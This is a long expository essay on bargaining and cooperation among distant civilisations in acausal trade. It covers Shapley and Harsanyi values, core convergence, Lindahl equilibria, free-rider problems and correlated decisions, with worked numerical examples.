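If three kinds of gloves are useful only as a set, equal totals of each kind don't determine the shares. Mertens notes in *The Shapley Value in the Non Differentiable Case* that different finite versions of this market can have quite different values. Call the gloves A, B and C. Samples from a finite population deviate slightly from the usual proportions, and these deviations determine which kind is scarcest. If all owners are equally small, each kind is scarcest a third of the time and gets a third of the total. Suppose instead that the owners of C are far smaller than the others, although all are tiny. The amount of C in a sample then barely deviates by comparison, so C is scarcest only when A and B are both more plentiful than expected, which has probability 1/4. C therefore gets a quarter of the total, and A and B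 get 3/8 each.

So it can matter whether we treat a civilisation as one party or as billions of individuals, even if the population is so large that neither a single civilisation nor a single individual makes a visible difference. *Values and Derivatives* extends the diagonal formula to many games with kinks by averaging, but a formula doesn't determine which finite population distant partners should imagine. A similar problem arises if a few parties are large enough to matter individually. Neyman describes a class of such games in which the usual axioms allow infinitely many values.

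### Paying for contributions without money

Distant partners cannot pay each other, so a total *v*(*S*) that they can divide freely doesn't exist. In 1967, Shapley proposed a way around this. Choose a weight *λ<sub>i</sub>* for each party and pretend that weighted utility is transferable. The worth of a coalition is then the largest weighted sum that its members can achieve for themselves:

$$v_\lambda(S) = \max_{x \in F(S)} \sum_{i \in S} \lambda_i x_i$$

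where *F*(*S*) is the feasible set of coalition *S*. Now compute the Shapley value of this imaginary game and divide each party's share by its weight to get a utility. If the parties can produce these utilities without any payments, accept the result. Otherwise try other weights. Under fairly general conditions some weights work, although a few of them may be zero and there may be more than one solution.

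Every accepted outcome maximises a weighted sum, as in Oesterheld's proposal. But as with the Nash solution, nobody can choose the weights before working out the deal.

With two parties, the construction leads to the Nash solution. Each party gets what it could have alone plus half of the weighted surplus, so *λ*<sub>1</sub>*g*<sub>1</sub> = *λ*<sub>2</sub>*g*<sub>2</sub>, where *g*<sub>1</sub> and *g*<sub>2</sub> are the gains. The weights are therefore inversely proportional to the gains, as in the Nash solution. The same is true for any number of parties if nobody gains unless everybody agrees, so the two rules differ only when smaller groups can achieve something by themselves.

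To compare them, suppose A, B and C have different values. A and B can each contribute to the three value systems in any combination, as long as each party's squared contributions add up to 1. C's squared contributions add up to *r*², where *r* is C's capacity. Coalitions can count on nothing from outsiders. A and B each have a weight of 1.

| C's capacity | Rule | C's weight | Utility of A and B (each) | Utility of C |
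|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Shapley | 0 | 1.41 | 0 |
| 0 | Nash | 0.50 | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | Shapley | 0.69 | 1.59 | 1.10 |
| 0.5 | Nash | 0.78 | 1.55 | 1.20 |
| 1 | Both | 1 | 1.73 | 1.73 |

If C can't do anything for anyone, the Nash solution still gives it twice the gain of A or B. Shapley's rule gives C nothing, because any positive weight would give it more from A and B than its marginal contributions. C's weight increases as it contributes more.

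The rule also works well in Treutlein's three-party example, where parties 1 and 2 can help each other and party 3 has little to offer. With weights of 1, 1 and ½, party 3 adds 1.5 to every coalition, which is only the weighted value of the 3 units it produces for itself. It therefore gets a utility of 3, and parties 1 and 2 get 5 each. This outcome is stable, unlike the Nash outcome.

If party 3's help is worth 1 to each of the others instead of 0.5, it still adds 1.5 when it arrives first or second, but 2 when it arrives last, because it can then help both. Its average contribution is about 1.67, so it gets a utility of 3.33. Parties 1 and 2 get 5.17 each, and this outcome is stable too. Shapley's rule doesn't guarantee stability, as the glove market shows, but it avoids the instability that comes from sharing gains with parties who contribute nothing.

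### Contributions in a large population

The diagonal formula shows what these weights look like when there are many parties. Suppose there are thousands of parties, all with different values, and let *r<sub>i</sub>*² be the sum of the squares of party *i*'s contributions. Let *R* be the sum of all capacities and *Q* the sum of all squared weights. The largest weighted sum the whole population can produce is *R*√*Q*, and a perfect sample at scale *t* can produce *tR*√(*tQ*).

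When party *i* joins this sample, it can add *r<sub>i</sub>*√(*tQ*) by working for its members. Its arrival also gives the others somebody new to help, which adds about *λ<sub>i</sub>*²*R*√*t*/(2√*Q*). The average of √*t* over all scales is 2/3, so the party's share is

$$\varphi_i = \frac{2}{3}\, r_i \sqrt{Q} + \frac{1}{3}\cdot\frac{\lambda_i^2 R}{\sqrt{Q}}$$

A third of the formula thus rewards a party for being easy to benefit. Without payments, though, the share must equal what the party actually receives when everybody maximises the weighted sum, which is *λ<sub>i</sub>*²*R*/√*Q* in weighted terms. The two are equal only if

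$$\frac{\lambda_i^2 R}{\sqrt{Q}} = r_i \sqrt{Q}$$

The left side is the weighted value of what the party receives, and the right side is the weighted value of what it does for everyone. Each party therefore gets back exactly the value it contributes, as in the market between Alice and Bob in the section on the Nash solution. The weights are proportional to the square roots of the parties' capacities.

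Suppose half of 10,000 parties have a capacity of 1 and the other half have a capacity of ¼. If parties are paid for their contributions, the more productive ones have twice the weight of the others, and the utilities are about 79 and 40. Under the Nash solution with equal exponents, everybody gets about 62.5. Differences in productivity barely affect the Nash solution because what a party could produce for itself is so small compared with its gain. The choice between the two rules can therefore matter a great deal in a large population, at least for parties that contribute much more or less than average.

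This calculation depends on all parties having different values. If many agents share the same values, a coalition's members also benefit from outsiders working for the same goals, so the coalition's worth depends on what those outsiders do.

### One scheme for Nash and Shapley

Harsanyi had already published another solution in 1963, in which every coalition pays its members a *dividend*. In the glove market, each pair of a left-glove owner and a right-glove owner produces 1 and pays ½ to each member. The left-glove owner belongs to two such pairs and would collect 1, and the right-glove owners would collect ½ each. These payments total 2, but the three parties can produce only 1. The coalition of all three therefore pays each member a dividend of −1/3, which leaves (2/3, 1/6, 1/6), the Shapley value.

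When utility is not transferable, Harsanyi's solution requires all members of a coalition to receive equal weighted dividends, with the same weights in every coalition. Each smaller coalition must also be able to deliver what it promises its members. Shapley's construction requires this only of the deal among all parties, so the two solutions can differ. Both give the Nash solution when two parties bargain from a fixed disagreement point, and the Shapley value when utility is transferable and every coalition has a fixed worth.

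In *Unifying Bargaining*, a series of posts, Diffractor rediscovered Harsanyi's solution by a different route, starting from the *CoCo value* (short for cooperation and competition), which applies to games with money. In the series' main example, Bob and Alice sell hot dogs at a beach or an airport. Together they earn the most, 250 dollars, if Alice takes the beach and Bob the airport. To divide this sum, they imagine that each tries to earn as much as possible relative to the other. Both would then go to the beach, where Alice would make 100 dollars and Bob 50. Alice therefore gets this difference of 50 dollars, and they split the remaining 200 equally, which gives Alice 150 and Bob 100.

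With more parties, the CoCo value becomes a Shapley value in which every coalition competes against everybody else. To extend it to parties without money, Diffractor adds weights that act as prices at the chosen outcome, which leads back to Harsanyi. One scheme includes the Nash solution, the Shapley value and the CoCo value, and only in that sense are they "all equivalent", as the series introduces them. If the three glove owners must all agree before anyone gets anything, each receives a third. If a left and a right glove can leave together, the shares are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6.

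The scheme also has the serious defect that its imaginary contests reward threats, as Diffractor discusses in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*. If a party acquires an option that it is indifferent to but that its opponent would pay 1,000 dollars to avoid, it can demand 500 dollars for not using it. All parties then have a reason to invent new ways of hurting each other. Treutlein's doubts about coercion apply here, because a distant partner could profit from a threat without carrying it out.

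Diffractor suggests that the parties divide the surplus over a fallback in which each does what is best for itself given what the others do. But there are usually many such fallbacks, and with more than two parties it is unclear how to define what a coalition could earn. Diffractor asks whether everyone outside the coalition would be fighting or forming teams of their own, and leaves the problem open.

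### Coalitions that never form

Any rule based on marginal contributions depends to some degree on what smaller coalitions would have achieved, which nobody ever observes because all parties join the deal. Suppose the numbers in Treutlein's example of the cathedral, the temple and the gardens are dollars. Party 3's Shapley value is $11 if it expects parties 1 and 2 to cooperate when it is alone, and about $14.30 if it expects them to build for themselves. The only evidence for which expectation is right is what the partners can infer about each other's reasoning.

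The number of these hypothetical coalitions is another problem, since it doubles with each additional value system. Sampling arrival orders at random would give a good estimate without listing every coalition, but we would still have to know what each sampled coalition could do. The diagonal formula needs much less information because it uses only scaled-down copies of the actual population. A deal among billions of small parties of a few types may therefore be easier to calculate than a deal among thirty large ones, provided that the game is smooth and like-minded outsiders don't complicate the calculation.

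Partners would also have to settle on the Shapley value. Economists have designed bargaining procedures that lead to it. In Faruk Gul's 1989 model, parties meet in random pairs and one can buy the other's resources. In Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell's 1996 model, a randomly chosen party makes a proposal to everyone and may have to drop out if anyone refuses. But other procedures have other results. Polanski and Vega-Redondo's *Coalition bargaining in repeated games* lists five well-known models, including Hart and Mas-Colell's, that can lead to the Shapley value, a point in the core or a third solution called the nucleolus, depending on how the parties meet and bargain. Acausal trade has no bargaining procedure, so these models support the Shapley value mainly by making it more prominent.

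The Shapley value is most prominent in games with transferable utility, where its extensions coincide. Without transfers, partners have to choose among at least three extensions: Shapley's, Harsanyi's, and the Maschler–Owen consistent value. Hart and Mas-Colell's procedure leads to the consistent value when payments are impossible. Salamanca, in *Conditional Random Dictatorship and the Value of a Bayesian Cooperative Game*, reaches it from another principle, under which one party, chosen at random, dictates the outcome as long as the others are still willing to take part. Two distant partners could therefore both reward contributions, agree on what every coalition could do, and still use different weights.

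## Does a larger population leave fewer stable deals?

The core often contains many outcomes, and different rules for choosing among them select different ones. Perhaps a large enough population would make such a rule unnecessary. The economist Francis Edgeworth argued in 1881 that two traders can settle on many different exchanges, but that fewer deals remain stable as more traders join, until only those a competitive market would produce are left. If *Edgeworth's conjecture* held for distant partners, they wouldn't have to guess which bargaining rule the others use.

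### A market with two goods

Suppose each type A trader owns one unit of good *x*, each type B trader owns one unit of good *y*, and a trader who ends up with amounts *x* and *y* gets utility √(*xy*). With one trader of each type, an efficient deal gives A a share *s* of both goods and B the rest, so their utilities are *s* and 1 − *s*. A trader with only one good gets zero utility, so neither can do better alone, and every such split is in the core.

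With two traders of each type, some of these splits are no longer stable. Suppose each A gets 0.4 and each B gets 0.6. Two As and one B together own two units of *x* and one of *y*, which give them a total utility of √2, or about 1.414. They can divide this total however they like by giving each member a share of the whole bundle. If they leave and B takes 0.605, each A gets about 0.405, so all three do better. The other B is left with only its unit of *y*, which gives it no utility.

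With *r* traders of each type, *r* As and *r* − 1 Bs can produce a total of √(*r*(*r* − 1)). They can pay each B its old 1 − *s* and still have more than *s* for each A if

$$s < \sqrt{r(r-1)} - (r-1)$$

By symmetry, a coalition of *r* Bs and *r* − 1 As blocks every *s* that is too far above one half. No other coalition blocks any further splits, because only the ratio of As to Bs matters, and among coalitions with unequal numbers of As and Bs, these two have the ratios closest to one.

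| Traders of each type | Range of *s* in the core |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 2 | 0.414 to 0.586 |
| 3 | 0.449 to 0.551 |
| 10 | 0.487 to 0.513 |
| 1,000 | 0.4999 to 0.5001 |

A market would lead to exactly one half. The two goods would have the same price, and everyone would sell half a unit of one to buy half a unit of the other.

The core shrinks because nobody can get more than the others would lose without them. Ten traders of each type produce a total of 10, and without one of the Bs the rest could still produce 9.487, a loss of 0.513. If a B demands more than that, the others would rather do without that trader. In a large population, this marginal contribution approaches one half for both types. One half for each trader adds up to the whole total, so if nobody can get more than one half, nobody can get noticeably less either.

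### What the proofs assume

Edgeworth considered two goods and two types of trader. In 1963, Gerard Debreu and Herbert Scarf proved the conjecture for any fixed number of goods and types, where the population grows by adding the same number of copies of each type. *Core of a replica economy* (Border, 2006) gives a version of their proof that assumes traders want more of every good, have continuous preferences, and prefer a mixture of two equally good bundles to either one.

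The proof begins by showing that traders of the same type get the same bundle in any core outcome. If they didn't, the worst-treated traders, one of each type, could form a coalition and give each member the average bundle of its type. The coalition would have enough goods to do this because the averages add up to exactly what its members own.

Take a deal that survives however many copies we add, and list every exchange that would make some type of trader better off than the deal does. Suppose some of these exchanges balanced when combined in the right proportions, for example if two As together gave up what one B received and received what the B gave up. With enough copies, a coalition with two As for every B could carry out these exchanges and block the deal. The deal survives, so no such combination exists. A flat surface therefore separates the desirable exchanges from those that balance,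 much as in the proof of Harsanyi's theorem, and its direction gives one price for each good. At these prices, anything a trader would prefer costs at least as much as the trader's own goods are worth. For a market equilibrium it must cost strictly more, which follows if, for example, everyone starts with some of every good. The traders in the example above don't, but we can calculate their core directly.

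Aumann (1964), in *Markets with a Continuum of Traders*, objects to the fixed number of types because the theorem is only useful if each type has many more members than there are types, whereas real traders usually differ in what they own and want. He instead represents the traders as a continuum, like the points on a line, and proves that the core then equals the set of market equilibria.

Aumann's proof doesn't assume that traders fall into types, that they prefer mixtures, or that they can compare every pair of bundles. It does assume that every good is present in the market, that every trader wants more of each good, and that preferences are continuous. It also needs a technical condition that lets him add up over groups of traders. The theorem doesn't guarantee that an equilibrium exists, since both sets could be empty. It also excludes traders large enough to matter individually, such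 as General Motors, which Aumann gives as an example.

Real populations are finite, so we also need to know how close their core outcomes are to a market's. Anderson (1978), in *An Elementary Core Equivalence Theorem*, answers this without assuming a taste for mixtures. For any core outcome there are prices, adding up to one, at which

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big|\,p \cdot (x_i - \omega_i)\big| \;\le\; \frac{2L}{n}\, M$$

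Here *n* is the number of traders, *L* is the number of goods, *p* is the list of prices, *ω<sub>i</sub>* and *x<sub>i</sub>* are the bundles that trader *i* starts and ends with, and *M* is the largest amount of any one good that anyone starts with. The left side is the average difference in value between what a trader ends with and what it starts with. In a market this would be zero. A similar bound limits how much a trader could save by buying something it prefers.

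With ten traders of each type, the bound is 0.2, although the actual difference is at most 0.013. With a billion of each, the bound is two billionths. But the bound grows with the number of goods. If there are a thousand equally expensive goods and everyone owns one unit of one of them, each trader's property is worth 0.001, and it takes two million traders to bring the bound down to that level. If every new trader brings a new good, the bound never becomes informative.

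### The weights behind a market

A market equilibrium also maximises a weighted sum of utilities, as Takashi Negishi showed in 1960. *The Economy's Potential* (2022) gives each party's weight as the inverse of its marginal utility of income, which is the extra utility it would get from one more unit of money.

Each party spends its money so that the last unit brings the same utility whatever it buys. If we divide each party's utility by its marginal utility of income and add up the results, one more unit of a good adds its price to the sum, whoever receives it. Moving goods between parties therefore can't increase the sum, provided that no one has increasing returns.

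As with the Nash solution, these weights depend on the outcome, and they don't always determine it. In the example with √(*xy*), both types have the same weight, but every split has the same total utility, so the weights alone aren't enough to select one half.

The weights are more informative if we use the logarithm of √(*xy*) as the utility, which keeps each party's tastes for the two goods the same but makes it more cautious about risk. A party's marginal utility of income is then the inverse of its wealth, so its weight is proportional to its wealth.

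Suppose there are now twice as many Bs as As. Everyone spends half of their wealth on each good, and there is twice as much *y*, so *x* costs twice as much. Each A is therefore twice as wealthy as each B and gets twice the weight. In each group of one A and two Bs, the A gets half of the group's goods and each B gets a quarter. On the original scale, each A's utility is about 0.71 and each B's is about 0.35.

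The Nash solution with equal exponents would give everyone about 0.47 on that scale. But an A and a B who leave together own one unit of each good and can produce a total utility of 1, more than the 0.94 the Nash solution gives them, so such pairs block it. To get the market outcome, we have to use wealth as the exponent, so that each A counts twice as much as each B. Garg, Tao and Végh (2024) state the general result that a competitive equilibrium maximises a weighted product of utilities if these are concave and homogeneous, for example when doubling a bundle doubles its utility. A party's influence thus depends on how scarce its resources are. Here, doubling the number of Bs doesn't increase their combined share of the goods, although it would under the Nash solution.

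Paying parties for their contributions leads to the same outcome. In a sample with twice as many Bs as As, one more A adds ½√2, or about 0.71, whatever the sample's size, which is also what an A gets in the market. As Hart recounts, Aumann proved in 1975 that the outcomes of Shapley's rule without payments coincide with the core and the market equilibria if there is a continuum of traders and their utilities are smooth. Andreu Mas-Colell proved the corresponding result for growing finite populations in 1977.

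*Values of Non-Differentiable Markets with a Continuum of Traders* (Hart, 1977) shows that without smoothness, every outcome of Shapley's rule is still a market equilibrium, but some market equilibria may not be outcomes of Shapley's rule. In the market with equal numbers of left and right gloves, for example, any price for left gloves between 0 and 1 balances supply and demand, however many gloves there are, but Shapley's rule gives only the division in the middle. So even where Edgeworth was right that the core shrinks to the set of market equilibria, that set may contain more than one outcome.

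Gardner, in *Shapley Value And Lindahl Equilibrium For An Economy With A Public Good*, describes the three approaches as pure competition, coalition power and fair division. All three lead to the same outcome, and Neyman and Dubey (1994), in *An Equivalence Principle for Perfectly Competitive Economies*, find four axioms that only this outcome satisfies in smooth economies. But some well-known rules give different outcomes. Hart and Mas-Colell (1996) report in *Harsanyi Values of Large Economies* that Harsanyi's 1963 solution is not equivalent to market equilibrium in large economies.

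In a smooth market of small traders, bargaining among very many partners leads to a particular weighted sum. Partners who started from different principles could still end up using the same weights.

### When everyone benefits from the same work

The argument depends on the population being able to do almost as well, per person, without any one party. Suppose instead that each of *n* parties can produce one unit of utility for every member of its coalition at once, and assume for now that the parties can pay each other. Each member of a coalition of *k* parties then receives *k* units, so the coalition is worth *k*².

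All *n* parties together produce *n*², an average of *n* each. If one leaves, the rest produce *n*² − (*n* − 1)² = 2*n* − 1 less, almost twice the average. In the core, a party can receive as little as 1, which is all it could produce alone, or as much as 2*n* − 1. The range is 1 to 19 with ten parties and 1 to almost two billion with a billion parties.

Very unequal divisions can even be stable for everyone at once. If the parties get 1, 3, 5 and so on, up to 2*n* − 1, any *k* of them have at least *k*², the sum of the first *k* odd numbers, so they can't do better by leaving. In the market with equal numbers of As and Bs, the marginal contributions of a large population add up to almost exactly what it produces. Here they add up to almost twice as much, so capping everyone's payoff at their marginal contribution still leaves a lot to bargain over.

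The parties don't need money for this. Take 100 parties with different values, each of which can make any contributions whose squares add up to one, as in the earlier round examples. A coalition of *k* parties that counts on nothing from outsiders can give its members any utilities whose squares add up to *k*², so the squares of the utilities have to meet the same conditions as the payments in the last example. An equal deal gives each party 10, but a single party can get only 1 in some stable deals and about 14.1 in others.

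When one party gets only 1, the other 99 get about 10.05 each, hardly more than under equal treatment. The neglected party still cannot block the deal, because no smaller coalition can give that party more than 1 and each of its partners more than 10.05.

### Public goods and Lindahl prices

Economists know this problem from *public goods*, which everyone can use at the same time. For these goods, the counterpart of a market equilibrium is the *Lindahl equilibrium*. Each person pays a personal share of the cost of a public good and states how much of it they want. If one person wants more than another, the government raises the first person's share and lowers the other's, until everyone wants the same amount.

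Muench (1972), in *The core and the Lindahl equilibrium of an economy*, showed with an example that the core need not shrink to the Lindahl equilibrium when there are public goods. Takahashi's *The Core Involving Public Goods Revisited* uses a diagram to show a stronger result for an economy with two people, one private good and one public good. If we copy both people any number of times and increase the public good in proportion, every deal in the core stays there.

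Takahashi repeats Duncan Foley's explanation that a coalition that leaves loses the public goods outsiders would have provided, and the more people it excludes, the more it loses. In a private market, two As can drop a B and buy from another, but with public goods, the departing coalition has to replace everything the excluded people were contributing. The explanation assumes that the coalition can't keep using what outsiders produce. Conley (1992) makes the same assumption when defining the core in *Convergence Theorems on the Core of a Public Goods Economy*.

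Conley finds two conditions under which the core does shrink to the Lindahl equilibria. The first is that the value of doubling the supply of public goods, measured in private goods, falls towards zero as the supply grows. Someone with ten cable channels might pay a lot for ten more, but someone with a thousand would hardly notice another thousand. The second condition, almost the opposite, is that everyone wants public goods so strongly that an extra unit is always worth at least some fixed amount of private goods, however large the supply. He reports that his companion paper shows such conditions generically fail, so the core generically doesn't shrink.

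Few of the values discussed so far meet either condition. Each doubling adds the same amount of utility with logarithmic returns, and more than the last with square-root returns, so in neither case does the value of a doubling fall towards zero. A wish for a single proof of the Riemann hypothesis meets the first condition, but such values aren't additively separable. The second condition is hard for partners with different values to meet, because each may care nothing about much of what the others produce.

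### Markets among partners who cannot deliver anything

To see which kind of economy acausal trade resembles, consider two types with *r* agents each. Every agent can produce *x* for type A and *y* for type B, in any combination with *x*² + *y*² = 1. In one version, each contribution benefits a single agent. The As might each want monuments to themselves, for example. In the other version, all As want the same kind of monument and don't care who builds it or where, so each contribution benefits every A. The Bs are like the As in each version. This is the utility an A can get in the core, divided by *r* in the second version to make the columns comparable:

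| Agents of each type | Help benefits one agent | Help benefits all who share the value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 1.73 | 1 to 1.73 |
| 2 | 1.29 to 1.53 | 1 to 1.73 |
| 3 | 1.34 to 1.48 | 1 to 1.73 |
| 10 | 1.40 to 1.43 | 1 to 1.73 |

When help benefits only one agent, the core shrinks toward equal treatment, at about 1.41, as the population grows. When help benefits everyone with the same values, the core contains every Pareto optimal deal in which neither value system loses, and adding copies doesn't remove any of them. A coalition with only some of the As can't do better for A's values than one with all of them, so having more As creates no new way to block a deal.

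Adding copies of each party doesn't make an unstable deal stable either. In Treutlein's example, parties 1 and 2 do better without party 3. If there were a million agents of each type, all those of types 1 and 2 could still leave together.

The second version is much closer to acausal trade. Distant partners can't send an agent anything, so it gains from a deal only if it cares about what happens where they are. An agent that only wants a comfortable life for itself gains nothing. For most values that distant partners can promote, their efforts benefit everyone who holds the value, although an agent could have a personal goal they can further, such as having monuments to itself on as many planets as possible. In Treutlein's model, too, each contribution to a value system benefits every agent of the type that holds it.

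The population could also grow by adding new value systems instead of copies. Helping one value system then does nothing for the others, which makes the help look more like a private good. But every new party now also brings a new good, so Debreu and Scarf's theorem doesn't apply and Anderson's bound is useless. In the example with 100 different values, the range of stable outcomes for a single party widens as more parties join. It runs from 1 to 1.73 with two parties and from 1 to 14.1 with a hundred. Treutlein leaves open whether values form a fairly small number of clusters or there are as many types as agents. In these examples, the core doesn't shrink to a single deal in either case.

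Edgeworth's argument therefore does little to help distant partners choose their weights. In the earlier example, three quarters of all agents have one value system and a quarter have another, with square-root returns. Without a deal, the two systems get 0.75 and 0.25 per agent. Every Pareto optimal deal between (0.75, 0.66) and (0.97, 0.25) is in the core, so the weights can range from about 1.1:1 to about 3.9:1 in favour of the more common value system.

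The Nash solution, (0.92, 0.39), has weights of 2.4 to 1. In the Lindahl equilibrium, all the agents with a given value system together pay as much for its benefits as what they produce is worth. This leads to (0.87, 0.50), with weights of 1.7 to 1. The Nash solution gives the same outcome when zero means that nobody works for either value system. Both deals are stable with four agents and remain stable with four trillion.

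## Why contribute when one party among billions makes no visible difference?

Even if no coalition wants to leave a deal, each member may prefer to let the others carry it out. If a billion civilisations help one another, any one of them could stop helping, save the effort and lose almost nothing, because the help it receives comes from the others.

### The ordinary free-rider problem

The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that large groups often fail to act in their common interest because no single member's contribution makes a noticeable difference. In a small group, one member may gain so much from a shared benefit that it is willing to provide it alone. In a large group, each member gets only a tiny part of what its own contribution achieves, and it benefits from what the others contribute anyway. Olson concluded that large groups need "selective incentives", such as insurance that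 a union offers only to its members.

Oesterheld describes a version of Hofstadter's game in which each of twenty players either takes $5 or gives $2 to each of the other nineteen. Everyone gets $38 if all give and $5 if all take. But a player always gets $5 more by taking, whatever the others do. With a billion players, each would get almost two billion dollars if all gave, and taking would still pay $5 more.

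People on Earth can try to solve the problem with a contract, but George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite showed in 1990 that this becomes harder as the group grows if nobody knows what the project is worth to the others. Suppose it costs $1 per person, and each person has an even chance of valuing it at $3 or at nothing. A million people will almost certainly value it at about $1.50 on average, so they should go ahead. If taking part is voluntary, those who value the project at nothing won't pay, so the others have to pay about $2 each. But any of them can pretend to value it at nothing, and if the project goes ahead anyway, as it probably will, she gets it for free. The contract can therefore charge her at most $3 times the amount by which her answer changes the probability that the project goes ahead.

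In a large group, this amount is tiny. Nabil Al-Najjar and Rann Smorodinsky showed in 2000 that if people's information is independent and somewhat random, only a limited number of them can have more than a given amount of influence, however large the population. In the example, the squares of everyone's influences can't add up to more than 1, whatever rule turns the answers into a decision. At most 100 people can therefore each change the probability by ten percentage points or more. Among a million people, the average influence is at most one in a thousand, so the contract raises at most $0.0015 per person. The project then has at most a 0.15 percent chance of going ahead, even though almost everyone would agree it is worth its cost.

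### What carries over to partners who never meet

Distant partners face a severe form of Olson's free-rider problem. Helping a value system benefits everyone who holds it, including those who do nothing in return, and no one can offer selective incentives to a civilisation they can't contact.

Dishonest answers are mostly not a problem, because partners act on their beliefs about the population, which leaves an agent no one to mislead about its values. But an agent can still keep its resources for itself without anyone ever finding out.

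The limit on each person's influence depends on the assumption that people's answers are independent. Al-Najjar and Smorodinsky measure influence by comparing the probability of the outcome given one answer with its probability given another, as an evidential decision theorist does when she evaluates an action. If all the answers were perfectly correlated, each person's answer could change the probability of the project from 0 to 1. A causal decision theorist would object that this isn't influence, because changing one person's answer leaves the others as they were.

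### How much correlation is enough?

Suppose cooperating costs an agent *c*, and each of the other *n* − 1 agents brings it a benefit *b* by cooperating. Let *r* be the difference that the agent's own decision makes to the probability, by its own lights, that any given other agent cooperates. On the evidential view, cooperating pays if

$$(n-1)\,r\,b > c$$

In the game with twenty players, *r* has to be above 13 percent, but with a billion players, 2.5 in a billion is enough. A larger population therefore makes cooperation easier to justify, which is the opposite of what Olson concluded.

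Oesterheld is willing to assume that 99.99 percent of agents don't correlate with us, since many have presumably never heard of superrationality. If a billion agents remain, and our cooperation raises the probability that each of them cooperates by 1 percentage point, we can expect 10 million more cooperators.

He distinguishes this from betting on a tiny chance of an enormous prize. Suppose a box contains a million balls, each with an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being blue. The box almost certainly contains between 900 and 1,100 blue balls, although any particular ball is probably not blue. Similarly, a small influence on each of a billion agents adds up to a large and fairly predictable effect if their decisions are otherwise mostly independent. If there were instead a 1 percent chance that all of them would follow our decision and a 99 percent chance that none would, the expected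 number who follow it would be the same, but we would probably achieve nothing.

The condition is too simple when some of the other agents share our values, because our cooperation is also evidence that those agents will make the same sacrifice. Treutlein gives an example with two equally likely types of agent, in which each agent can produce either 3 units for its own values or 2 units for each type's values. With only one other agent, cooperation is worse for both even if their decisions are perfectly correlated. Each expects 4 units if both cooperate and 4.5 if both work for themselves, because half the time they already share the same values and would only lose by compromising. With ten others, each agent expects 22 units if all cooperate and 18 if none do.

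Now suppose the correlations are imperfect. Let *m* be the number of other agents, and let our cooperation raise the probability of cooperation by *r<sub>s</sub>* for those who share our values and by *r<sub>o</sub>* for those who don't. Half of the others share our values, and each of them costs us one unit by cooperating. Each of the rest brings us two. After subtracting the one unit that we give up ourselves, we gain if

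$$r_o\,m - \tfrac{1}{2}\,r_s\,m > 1$$

If the two correlations, *r<sub>o</sub>* and *r<sub>s</sub>*, are equal, their shared value *r* only has to exceed 2/*m* for cooperation to be worthwhile. With a billion others, that threshold is two in a billion. But if *r<sub>o</sub>* is less than half of *r<sub>s</sub>*, cooperation isn't worthwhile in a population of any size.

Numbers also don't help if each agent can only help a few others. Oesterheld considers *n* agents with unrelated goals whose decisions are perfectly correlated. Each can produce *b<sub>u</sub>* for itself or *b<sub>other</sub>* for each of *k* randomly chosen agents. If everyone chooses to help, an agent has a chance of *k*/*n* of receiving help from each of the *n* agents, so it expects *k* times *b<sub>other</sub>*. Helping therefore pays if

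$$k\,b_{\text{other}} > b_u$$

The number of agents cancels out. If the correlation *k* is 1, an agent should help a stranger whenever this produces even slightly more than helping itself, so its own values get no priority. If the correlation is only 1 percent and there are many agents, helping a stranger has to produce about a hundred times as much as helping itself, and adding more agents doesn't change this. A tiny correlation is sufficient when each agent's work can benefit very many others, as it does when they share a value system.

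### Why not make an exception for oneself?

An agent could try to benefit from others' cooperation without cooperating itself. Oesterheld imagines a player called Dennis who would like the rational policy to be "cooperate, unless your name is Dennis". If everyone followed it, Dennis would get $43 and the others $36 each. But each of the other players would want to exempt themselves rather than Dennis, so if Dennis makes an exception for himself, that is evidence that the others do the same, in which case everyone gets $5.

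An action taken for a reason is evidence only about agents to whom the same reason applies. If Anna bandages her right arm because it is bleeding, we can expect Bob to bandage his left arm when that one is bleeding. We have no reason to expect him to bandage Anna's arm or his own right arm. Similarly, cooperating because of superrationality is no evidence about what people who dismiss the idea will do.

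Knowing too much about the others can also remove the reason to cooperate. In another of Oesterheld's examples, a player is about to post her decision to give when a postal worker, who has learned to predict these games almost perfectly, tells her that 18 of the other 19 players will take. She now learns almost nothing new about the others from her own choice, so *r* is close to zero and she should take. She should also take if she hears that all of them will give. The postal worker tells every player what the rest will do, which is why nearly all of them take. If they had all resolved to give no matter what they were told, they could have expected a much better prediction. Oesterheld therefore recommends being updateless, as he does for choosing the weights.

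A simple model gives a rough estimate of how many other decisions an agent can know about before its own stops mattering. Suppose the agent at first considers every possible share of cooperators among similar agents equally likely, and treats its own decision as one more observation. If it knows of no other decisions, its cooperation raises the probability that another agent cooperates by a third. If it already knows of a million decisions, the increase is only about one in a million. With a billion other partners, that is still about a thousand additional cooperators. The agent's own decision stops mattering only when it has seen about as many decisions as remain unseen.

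### Could cooperation make others defect?

Correlations can also be negative. If our cooperation made others less likely to cooperate, a large population would multiply the harm. Oesterheld finds this implausible. If we thought that 0.1 percent of the agents who have considered the question cooperate, and then learned that one randomly chosen agent does, we would raise our estimate, if only slightly. Some eccentric agents may reason as we do and then do the opposite, but evolution is unlikely to produce many of them.

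He also gives a mathematical limit. Write 1 for cooperating and 0 for defecting. The variance of the total number of cooperators is the sum of everyone's variances plus the covariances of all pairs, counted in both directions. It can't be negative, and no single agent's variance can exceed 1/4. The *n*(*n* − 1) covariances therefore add up to at least −*n*/4, so their average is at least

$$-\frac{1}{4(n-1)}$$

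An average agent's covariances with all the others therefore add up to at least −1/4, but can add up to as much as (*n* − 1)/4. With a billion agents, the upper limit is almost 250 million. If everyone is equally likely to cooperate, the lower limit means that an average agent's cooperation reduces the expected number of other cooperators by at most one.

This is only partly reassuring, because the limit applies to all agents together, while acausal trade depends on those with different values. Suppose two value systems are equally common, agents with the same values always make the same decision, and agents with different values always make opposite decisions. The average covariance is exactly at Oesterheld's limit, because the positive correlations within each half almost cancel the negative ones between the halves. But any agent who cooperates can be sure that every potential trading partner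 defects.

Such a pattern can't be as extreme when there are many value systems. With a hundred of them, the average correlation between different value systems can't be below about −1 percent, assuming agents who share values always act alike. Oesterheld's stronger argument is that agents who invert their own reasoning should be rare.

### An equilibrium that allows for correlation

In standard game theory, a *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices from which no player could gain by changing only its own choice. Treutlein shows that if utilities are additively separable, everyone in the Nash equilibria of his model does what is best for their own values in their own universe. To represent evidential cooperation, he needs an equilibrium in which a player's action can be evidence about the other players' actions.

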